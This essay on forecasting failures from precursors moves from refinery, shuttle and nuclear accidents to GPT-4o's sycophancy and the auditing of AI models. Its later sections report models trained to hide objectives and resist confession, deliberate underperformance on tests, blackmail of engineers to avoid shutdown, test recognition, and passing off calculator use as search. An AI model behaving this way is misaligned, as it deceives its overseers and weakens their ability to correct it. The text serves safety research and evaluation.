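BP's executives gave more weight to the refinery's injury rate, which was the lowest it had ever recorded. BP's vice-president for safety in refining said that they had considered intervening further but held back because injuries had fallen. British regulators had already told BP, after accidents at its Grangemouth site in Scotland, that injury rates were not a reliable guide to the risk of a major accident.

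Managers also had trouble ranking the refinery's weaknesses. The 2002 study found problems in both the process units and the supporting infrastructure. It recommended $235 million of extra maintenance, mostly for the infrastructure, but proposed no specific sum for the process units. Nobody did the further study needed to determine what those units required. Managers then spent money on real weaknesses, but the explosion happened in a process unit.

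The most specific warnings were in records that nobody had combined. The same blowdown system had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Staff left three of them out of the company's databases and recorded five as environmental releases, and the company investigated only two as safety incidents. Operators had also filled the tower above the range of its level gauge in more than three quarters of startups over the previous five years.

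Eight incidents without a disaster are weak evidence of safety, though anyone who had counted them might have been reassured. If each had a one in nine chance of causing an explosion, there would still be about a 39 per cent chance that none of them did. Even a much smaller chance of an explosion would have justified moving the occupied trailers, because they were so close to the drum. All the people who died were in or near those trailers, according to a news release from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, and the nearest trailer stood 121 feet from the drum.

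### Challenger

Two rubber O-rings sealed hot gas inside each joint of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On 28 January 1986 a joint leaked, and seven astronauts died. Engineers had first found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in a memo that a joint failure could be fatal. That month NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launching, but its managers waived it before every later flight. Thiokol's engineers were meanwhile working on a better design. The joint was one of hundreds of items on NASA's list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

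In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the danger was far less obvious to the engineers than it seems in hindsight. The signals were mixed because flights with damaged seals alternated with flights with intact ones. They were also weak because, although engineers suspected that cold had worsened the damage on a flight in January 1985, they thought such cold was unlikely to return. By late 1985 the signals were routine too, as engineers had seen so much damage that they expected it. After each flight they analysed the damage and found reasons to consider it tolerable, and the shuttle flew again.

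*Flirting with Disaster*, an article on accident precursors in Issues in Science and Technology, applies Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to the Challenger and Columbia disasters. Foam had struck the shuttle on many flights before it fatally damaged Columbia, and managers came to think the system was sturdier than it was. The article also mentions Concorde, whose burst tyres had punctured fuel tanks on five flights before the crash in 2000.

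The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest seal temperature at any earlier launch. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The engineers had seen bad seal damage at 53°F, but they had also seen damage at 75°F.

James Bagian, a former astronaut, had some sympathy for managers in this position. In *The Opportunity of Precursors* (2004), he wrote that people in any large project voice doubts at the last minute, often to protect themselves from blame. The manager then has to ask what data support the doubts. This is a fair point about casual doubts, but a formal recommendation from the manufacturer not to launch was presumably much rarer. It would help to know how many earlier launches a contractor had opposed in this way when judging how seriously NASA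 should have taken it, but Bagian gives no count.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, thought the danger was plain. He argued that the seals were not designed to erode, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and that earlier flights surviving it was no evidence of safety. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the right evidence but presented it badly.

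The commission's count supports Feynman and Tufte. The engineers had compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged seals, where no pattern stood out. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. This figure overstates the case a little, because the dividing line was chosen after the data were known. Boisjoly and several co-authors replied to Tufte that the engineers did not have all the temperatures he had used.

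Vaughan explains well why competent people missed the danger, but she does not show that it was impossible to see. As with the invented factories, the useful information was in the cases where nothing had gone wrong, and NASA could have collected it without time pressure during 1985. Even with the full table, nobody could have calculated the chance of losing the shuttle, since all seven flights with damaged seals had landed safely. The table showed only that cold made damage much more likely, and the next launch would be far colder than any before it. Delaying it by a day or two would have done very little harm compared with losing the shuttle and its crew.

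### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first short statement on the problem. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

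OpenAI then published a fuller review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison had found the first statement thin, but in a blog post with the same title (Willison, 2025), he compared the new one to a good postmortem of a service outage.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. For this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the model's memory and how recent its information was. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes had combined, as conditions do in Reason's account of accidents, to weaken the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

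Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems, but none of the tests required before release measured it.

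The company chose to release the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call" and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for stopping a release even when the figures looked good. Other changes included a test for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers.

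OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and had presumably considered other, unreleased versions. It also wrote its review after it knew the outcome. The experiments on hindsight suggest that a remark about a model feeling slightly off would seem more important after a public failure than it had a week earlier.

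The missing number makes a large difference. If five of 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about four of those and 19 of the 95 sound ones, only four of their 23 alarms are correct. A company that cancelled an update after every alarm would lose 19 sound ones, so it would soon learn to ignore its testers. But it could delay each of the 23 for a few days while someone worked out what felt wrong. For GPT-4o, that might have meant asking the testers for examples and then measuring how often the model agreed with mistaken users.

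BP and OpenAI both had reassuring figures that did not measure the danger. Low injury rates were little guide to the risk of explosions, and users' approval was a particularly poor check on a model that had learned to please them. The people with doubts at Texas City had much better evidence than OpenAI's testers, because they could point to specific hazards and a long record of leaks. OpenAI's testers had noticed a real problem but had not identified it.

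### Counting the warnings that came to nothing

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio after the steam generators lost their water supply, and the reactor began to lose coolant. The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 started almost exactly the same way, according to an editor's note to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* by Mike Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse. The Davis-Besse core survived, but the one at Three Mile Island partly melted.

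That summer the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to look for other events that could have led to core damage. An expert committee had recommended something similar in 1978, before the accident. The programme comes close to answering the question left open by the refinery, shuttle and chatbot cases, because its analysts also record warnings that come to nothing.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. The law requires plants to report certain failures and unusual events. Reviewers discard about 85 per cent of the reports as clearly minor. For the rest, an analyst takes a computer model of the plant, enters whatever failed, and leaves everything else at its usual probability of failure. The model then gives the probability that the event would have damaged the core. If equipment was broken but nothing else happened,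 the analyst calculates how much the fault raised that probability while it lasted. The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

The arithmetic is the same as for the missing barriers described earlier. Suppose a plant loses its outside power and has only two independent backup generators to protect the core, each of which fails one time in a hundred. The event scores one in 10,000, or one in a hundred if one generator was already out of service. In both cases, backup power may have worked and nobody may have been hurt. The score depends on how many defences were left, so it is much less open to outcome bias than a judgment based on how the event ended.

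Some scores are high. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment. Staff saved the reactors by improvising other ways to pump water. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* (Lochbaum, 2015) reports that the NRC later estimated a 39 per cent chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment.

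| Period | Events or reports screened | Precursors among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | About 19,400 | 169 | 0.9% |
| Fiscal year 2013 | 458 | 17 | 3.7% |
| 2024 | 165 | 9 | 5.5% |

The first row comes from Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, the second from Lochbaum, and the third from Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. Hunter also counts a tenth precursor in 2024, which the plant had not reported. Lochbaum attributes most of the increase in the share up to 2013 to the NRC, which stopped requiring reports of many minor events, so the increase does not mean that plants have become more dangerous.

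Even the most serious precursors nearly always end without an accident. The NRC lists seven significant ones from June 1985 onwards, the latest in 2002, with estimated probabilities of core damage between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. These add up to about 0.03, so if they are accurate, there was roughly a 97 per cent chance that all seven would end without core damage, as they did. The remaining 3 per cent chance of a nuclear accident was well worth preventing, even though every one of the seven could be called a false alarm.

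The scores can also be used to rank the warnings. Hunter counted 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. Both began when a plant lost its outside power. An engineer could therefore tell which events to study first, which the managers at Texas City could not do from a list of audit findings. Hunter also looked at the inspection findings that had added most to the risk of an event, and most often traced them to inadequate procedures and to programmes that had failed to correct known problems, both of which are latent conditions.

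The NRC's analysts can do this because they study one kind of disaster, and engineers have modelled reactors' safety systems in detail. The analysts know which defences must fail before a fault damages the core, and they have decades of records on how often each one fails. Nobody had a comparable model of how a combination of training rewards would change a chatbot's personality.

Their count has gaps as well. Plants do not usually have to report the failure of one part of a system with several backups, so analysts may miss it when two such failures overlap. Most of the models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, which analysts have to judge separately. If an event could lead to an accident in a way nobody has thought of, the model will score it too low.

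No one has been able to check the scores properly against accidents, either. Analysts estimated from the events of 1969 to 1979 that a reactor would suffer severe core damage about 2.3 times in every 1,000 years of operation. Much of that figure came from three events, which the NRC identified as Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California. American reactors have since run for about 4,000 reactor-years without another such accident, while the old rate would imply about nine. The estimate may have been too high, or the changes after Three Mile Island may have made reactors safer. The analysts' figure for 1980 and 1981 was 14 times lower, which would imply fewer than one accident in the whole period. Sattison warns against reading a trend into the figures, because the NRC has repeatedly changed its models and its rules for choosing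 events.

Lochbaum, who followed nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects on more practical grounds. He compares the programme to "an appendix on a mannequin" because the plant and the industry have already made or planned the necessary repairs by the time the analysts finish. He knew of no case in which a score had sped up or delayed a repair. The NRC's analysts have become faster in recent years, and they send their results to the plants. But if Lochbaum is right, the analysts have shown only that people can sort warnings by seriousness, not that the sorting prevents accidents.

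### Failing to identify and failing to act

The sociologist Westrum distinguished accidents caused by neglect from those caused by design flaws. In a letter published alongside Frosch's *Notes toward a Theory of Accident Precursors and Catastrophic System Failure*, he described neglect as leaving a known problem unfixed, and thought that Reason's latent pathogens probably belonged in that category. A design flaw is a problem that nobody has seen, often because nobody imagined what might go wrong. If Westrum is right, a better search for weaknesses would do little to prevent accidents from neglect, because people already know about the weaknesses involved.

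Texas City was mostly a case of neglect. The refinery's leaders and their superiors knew that its equipment was in poor condition. In late 2004 BP's refining executives told the refinery to cut its 2005 budget by 25 per cent. The refinery's leader argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it reversed. The Telos consultants noted that managers found it easier to put off spending on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

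BP's managers did, though, start several programmes, discipline people who broke rules and have staff record 48,000 observations of one another's behaviour in 2004. Most of this effort went into preventing unsafe acts, an approach Reason had warned against in 1990 because it treats tokens instead of types. The managers had identified the danger in general terms but misjudged what would reduce it, so they failed both to rank the warnings correctly and to act on them effectively.

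NASA and Thiokol had also found their weakness and were slowly repairing it, but they had not established before the last evening how much worse cold made it. OpenAI mainly failed to identify its problem. Its testers could not say what was wrong, and although its staff had known about the general risk of sycophancy, they had not yet built a test for it.

Organizations can measure how often they fail to act. Bagian ran the patient safety centre for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The department's hospitals had once acted after fewer than half of the events they analysed in depth. Under a new reporting system, more than 99 per cent of these analyses led to some corrective action, though Bagian acknowledged that not every action worked.

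Failure to identify a danger is harder to measure, and a count of reports can mislead. Bagian's staff once received a report of a patient pinned to an MRI scanner, which contains a powerful magnet, by "sandbags" filled with metal particles. They had no earlier reports of anything similar, so statistically it looked like a freak event. When they visited hospitals, they learned that scanners often pulled pens and paper clips out of people's pockets, and that these objects sometimes hit patients. Hospital staff had apparently thought this too ordinary to report.

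Bagian's centre found so many problems that it could easily have sent hospitals 100 safety alerts a day. It scored the problems by severity and probability and sent three or four alerts a month, or roughly one in 900, because staff who receive too many alerts stop reading them. Bagian accepted that a patient might be hurt by a problem for which the centre had decided not to send an alert. An investigator would then find the dated, unsent alert in the files, and it would look very much like an ignored warning.

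## Whether failures of AI models can be forecast before release

Before releasing a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, an AI company can estimate how often it will fail. A model is a file, so engineers can copy it, give the copies the same request thousands of times, and count the bad answers. BP could not have tested its Texas City refinery this way, by restarting it thousands of times and counting the explosions. Engineers can also train a flaw into a copy on purpose and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Testing a ferry inspector with a planted flaw, such as sending the ferry to sea without enough crew, would endanger the people aboard.

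Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know what searchers should find, so they can count how often searchers miss it. If they also include some copies of the model without the flaw, they can count false alarms. Misses are harder to count in studies of hospitals and factories. Shebl and her colleagues, for example, could only estimate how many failures their two teams had overlooked, because nobody had a complete list.

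In other ways a model resembles the organizations Reason wrote about. Training can leave it with a tendency that does no harm until a user makes a certain kind of request. The tendency is a latent condition, and the request is its trigger. Testers cannot try every request, so they may not find the tendency before release.

People also use models in settings that nobody has tested. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the company on an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI's staff saw unwanted behaviour that their existing tests had not caught.

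Combinations also make failures of AI models harder to forecast. Companies increasingly run models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and often work alongside other agents. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that quirks that are harmless in a single agent might compound into bad results for the whole group.

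### Blind searches for a planted flaw

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit faults in the way its answers earned rewards, and then to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective searched for it with various auditing tools, and three found it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares this result with an exercise by Taylor and colleagues, whose models deliberately did badly on tests. In that exercise, black-box access (sending a model messages and reading its replies) was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

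Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but with so few teams the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because people who know the flaw cannot search for it blind.

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this by using a language model as the investigator instead of human teams. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some agreed with users even when the users were wrong. Others gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, but behaved normally with everyone else. The researchers also trained all the models not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses at its hidden behaviour after each examination. An examination counted as a success if any guess was right.

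| What the investigator could use | Successful examinations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and the most effective extra tool | 58.0% |
| Conversation and a tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the most effective tool, a second model wrote many different openings, and the model under examination continued them as plain text instead of as a chat. The honesty tool altered the model's internal activity. It hindered the investigation because the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

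The training method greatly affected how often the investigator succeeded. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent with the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the easiest group on documents describing the behaviour. They had trained the hardest group on examples of the behaviour, and then more strictly against confessing to it. With the hardest group, the investigator did worse using nine of the 12 extra tools than using conversation alone. A company that had tried its tools only on the easiest group would be far too confident in them.

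A low success rate is less of a problem for the investigator than for a human inspector because the investigator is easy to run again. Using only conversation, it found one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in just one of 16 examinations of a model from the easiest group. If that is the true rate, ten more examinations would have about a 48 per cent chance of finding the behaviour at least once. But they would also produce up to 100 guesses, and somebody would have to work out which one was right, which is much the same problem that the manager with forty findings has.

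All 56 models had a planted flaw, and the investigator was told to identify it. The success rates therefore show how often it missed a flaw, but not how often it would report one in a model that had none. Real auditors don't know whether there is a flaw to find. To measure their false alarms, researchers would have to include some models without flaws and let the auditor answer that nothing was wrong.

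Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of narrow training changes a small part of a model, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely through it. If so, even 22 per cent is too optimistic an estimate for natural flaws.

### What outside evaluators can see

Reason thought that people could assess latent conditions if they had adequate access to the system and knowledge of it. The failure of black-box access in Taylor and colleagues' exercise supports the need for access, and the investigator's results support the need for knowledge. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity did worse than the best text-only tools. In some cases a tool produced accurate evidence about a flaw, but the investigator did not work out what it meant.

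At an AI company, access also means seeing how the company made the model and how its staff use it. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders had often tested only the final version, shortly before release. It said such tests could not have caught incidents like the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use, and testing the model alone cannot reveal weaknesses in those procedures.

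In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, what it called employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six evaluators had company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands, which is similar to what Reason asked for.

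Readers outside the company still see much less of the evidence than evaluators do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, though METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions. The evaluators may therefore have been able to judge the danger well, but outsiders could not check their judgment.

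OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this will include failures its own tests may have missed.

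OpenAI's terms for Transluce are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to review selected tests and a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They cannot publish results about internal-only models. They can ask for more access during the review and will report what OpenAI refused.

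NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

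Von Arx's complaint is serious. At Texas City, some of the best evidence that the refinery was unusually dangerous came from asking more than a thousand employees what they feared. Evaluators who see only an AI model's test results may miss what the developer's staff already know.

Embedded evaluators could also measure how much their access improves their forecasts. Before a release, they could deposit a dated list of the failures they expected, with probabilities, and ask evaluators with only black-box access to do the same. Comparing both lists with what happened would test Reason's condition directly. The company could keep the lists confidential until it was safe to publish them.

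### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

A company may test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to users who send billions a day. A failure that happens once in a million requests would probably not appear in the test but would happen thousands of times a day after release.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate such failures from a small test in which none occurs. They measure how likely each request is to produce a bad answer, which they call the request's elicitation probability, rather than recording only whether it produced one. The simplest way to measure this is to send the same request many times and count the bad answers. If the bad answer is one particular sentence, they can calculate its probability directly from the model, which is much faster.

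This resembles how the American nuclear regulator scores precursors, except that Jones and colleagues can measure the system itself instead of a computer model of it.

They found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. When n is large, approximately:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

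C and k are positive constants that depend on the model and the behaviour. To estimate them, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), keep the ten highest scores in the test, and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, to those ten points. With natural logarithms, k is −1/a and C is e^(b/a). They expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

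Suppose a company tests 1,000 requests. One in 100 has at least a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. A tenfold increase in requests has therefore cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula implies that each further tenfold increase will cut it by a third again, to about 2.67 and then 1.78.

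| Share of requests | Chance of a dangerous answer is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Sending each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly produce no dangerous answers. But among 100,000 requests of the same kind, the worst one is forecast to produce a dangerous answer about once in every 60 attempts.

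Many requests that are each low-risk can also add up to a large risk. If 10,000 users each send a request with a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous answer, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one user gets a dangerous answer. No single request looks alarming, and Cook described the flaws in a hospital the same way.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had another model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

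The true figures ranged over many powers of ten, so a tenfold error is less serious here than it would be in a weather forecast. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that used all the test requests instead of the worst ten. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

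The method also did fairly well on a different kind of failure. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when free to act.

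All these forecasts assume that future requests will be of the same kind as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change how they use a model, or when attackers adapt to its defences. They checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They think the trend would continue to billions of requests, but checking that before release would be expensive.

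### Predicted and observed rates

OpenAI did not need to invent requests because it already had a record of what its users asked. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, deleting the older model's last answer and having the new model write a replacement. The company first removes identifying details, and it uses only conversations from people who allow this. An automated grader then counts how often the new answers show each kind of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, the company measures the same rates in real use.

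Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It also made retrospective predictions for earlier models in the series, using about 1.3 million conversations in all from August 2025 to March 2026. Recording predictions before release is almost exactly what Reason's 1990 test requires.

The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a misbehaviour was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7. Half the predictions were less accurate than that, and OpenAI says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. It attributes most of the large errors to imperfections in the simulation, such as web searches that return different results from day to day, and expects to reduce them.

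A forecast is useful only if it improves on what a company already knows. Morrow and colleagues did not check this in their survey of nuclear plants, but OpenAI did, by comparing its simulation of deployment with a simple forecast that the new model's failure rates would match the previous model's. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation outperformed both that forecast and the company's usual tests with deliberately difficult requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that for GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted whether such rates would rise or fall in 92 per cent of cases.

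The evidence that the method can find an unfamiliar problem is weaker. An earlier model, GPT-5.1, used a web browsing tool to do sums while presenting this as a search, a habit OpenAI calls calculator hacking. OpenAI says this was the only new kind of misbehaviour it identified in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, and that its automated audit of simulated conversations would have found the habit before release. But the company already knew about calculator hacking when it said the audit would have found it. An automated audit is less open to hindsight bias than a human one, though people still chose its design and decided what counted as finding the problem. A better test would be whether the audit finds the next habit of this kind before anyone has identified it.

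The same applies to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Replaying old conversations would probably have produced many flattering answers, but OpenAI had no test for flattery at the time, so somebody would still have had to notice and count them.

The number of conversations also limits what the method can find. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10 per cent chance of including a case. A company whose users had 100 million conversations a day would see about ten cases daily. OpenAI recommends other methods for rare, severe failures, including asking people to attack the model on purpose.

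Evaluators without access to a company's records can use a less accurate version of this method to estimate how often common failures happen, but only for a model they can run. In a companion study, OpenAI had five of its recent models write new final answers to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. A sample of this size has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case of a failure that happens about three times in 100,000.

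OpenAI has also simulated agents, which is harder because a single task can involve hundreds of uses of software tools. It gave GPT-5.5 120,000 tasks that GPT-5.4 had done for OpenAI employees, and used another model to imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had enough information about the original task, a program built to distinguish real records from simulated ones did no better than chance. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation to check it, and the rates of misbehaviour matched those in real use, though only just within the margin of error. This shows the simulation was fairly realistic, but it does not test a forecast against a later release.

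### Repairing a type instead of a token

Once developers know that a model fails a test, they can train it until it passes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure in which models in a fictional dilemma sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model directly on cases like the test improved its score on that test, but not its results on separate audits. In Reason's terms, the training corrected individual failures (tokens) without correcting the underlying problem that produced them (the type).

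Training that looked much less like the test worked better. In one set of examples, the model advised people who faced ethical dilemmas, and training on these examples cut its misbehaviour on one test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour more than threefold. These results fit Reason's advice to repair the general weakness, including instances of it that nobody has imagined. The experiments used older Claude models, so the same training may not work as well on newer ones.

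They also show how a test can stop predicting failures. A low rate of blackmail is much weaker evidence about a model that has trained on similar cases than about one that hasn't. Tripod's designers changed their questions each time for the same reason. A developer can guard against this by keeping some audits out of training.

Some weaknesses come from how people organize a group of agents, which researchers can experiment on far more easily than a refinery. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams on twelve tasks. Ten were to write consulting proposals, and the other two were to write software, one program to sort patients who might have sepsis and one to recommend news. Teams behaved less safely than single agents. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and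 more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as somebody else's.

Jones then changed how the agents were organized but kept the same models. Having agents criticize each other's work or discuss it in a group chat did not reliably help. The team returned to the standard of a single agent when Jones either put one agent in charge of safety or had a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements. This is much better evidence about a latent condition than an accident inquiry can provide, because Jones could run the same task with and without the weakness.

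But results on one task were a poor predictor of results on another. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on one task and the smallest on another. A company that had tested only one of those tasks could have ranked it best or worst for teamwork, depending on the task. More capable models did not consistently have larger or smaller gaps.

The right repair may depend on the setting too, so someone who knows that a team of agents has a coordination problem may still have to find out which repair suits it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different user and had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. A team leader and clear priorities helped agents that were sharing a budget. With the food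 orders, blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more failed orders than trying again did.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Forecasts based on tests depend on a model behaving the same way in use as it does in tests. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and some behave better when they detect a test. Inspectors have a similar problem when staff tidy up a site before an announced visit, but inspectors can reduce it by arriving unannounced.

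OpenAI's results suggest that realistic conversations reduce the problem. When asked to classify conversations as tests or real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 per cent of real ones and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. It correctly identified nearly all the examples from some traditional tests. So the model could not reliably separate simulated conversations from real ones, at least when asked directly. OpenAI also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test, and found them at similar rates in real and simulated conversations.

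This depends on the model's reasoning being honest and legible. OpenAI accepts that its methods may miss some kinds of misbehaviour if future models leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

Researchers hope to get round this by reading a model's internal activity directly. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several such tools. Activation oracles, which describe the activity in plain language, beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 hidden behaviours. But the models that had received the stricter training against confession were the best at concealing their behaviour. With those models, the investigator did slightly worse on average using tools that read or altered internal activity than using conversation alone.

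### Whether AI failures are easier to forecast than accidents

The main reason to think AI failures are easier to forecast than accidents is the amount of data available. Researchers who followed 63 nuclear plants for a year had one score per plant and no serious accidents. OpenAI had more than a million conversations and could count thousands of events. It could also check a prediction within weeks of a release, while waiting for enough reactor accidents to check one might take more than a century.

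Repairs are also easier to evaluate in AI models than in industry, where a successful repair can leave it unclear whether the warning was correct. Engineers can keep a copy of the unrepaired model and run both versions on the same requests.

The first argument that AI failures are harder to forecast is that some people try to cause them. Unlike a high tide that happens to coincide with a ferry's open doors, an attacker will try one request after another until something works, and will tell others about it. How often a request appeared in last month's conversations is then a poor guide to how often it will appear next month. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who did not adapt, which is the easier case.

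AI systems also change faster than most industrial ones. OpenAI's study covered at least four successive models in about seven months, while a reactor may run for decades with the same basic design. OpenAI found that changes in what users asked caused less of its forecast error than faults in the simulation, but the models it studied were versions of a similar chatbot. A first release of agents that control bank accounts or laboratory equipment would have no comparable history to replay.

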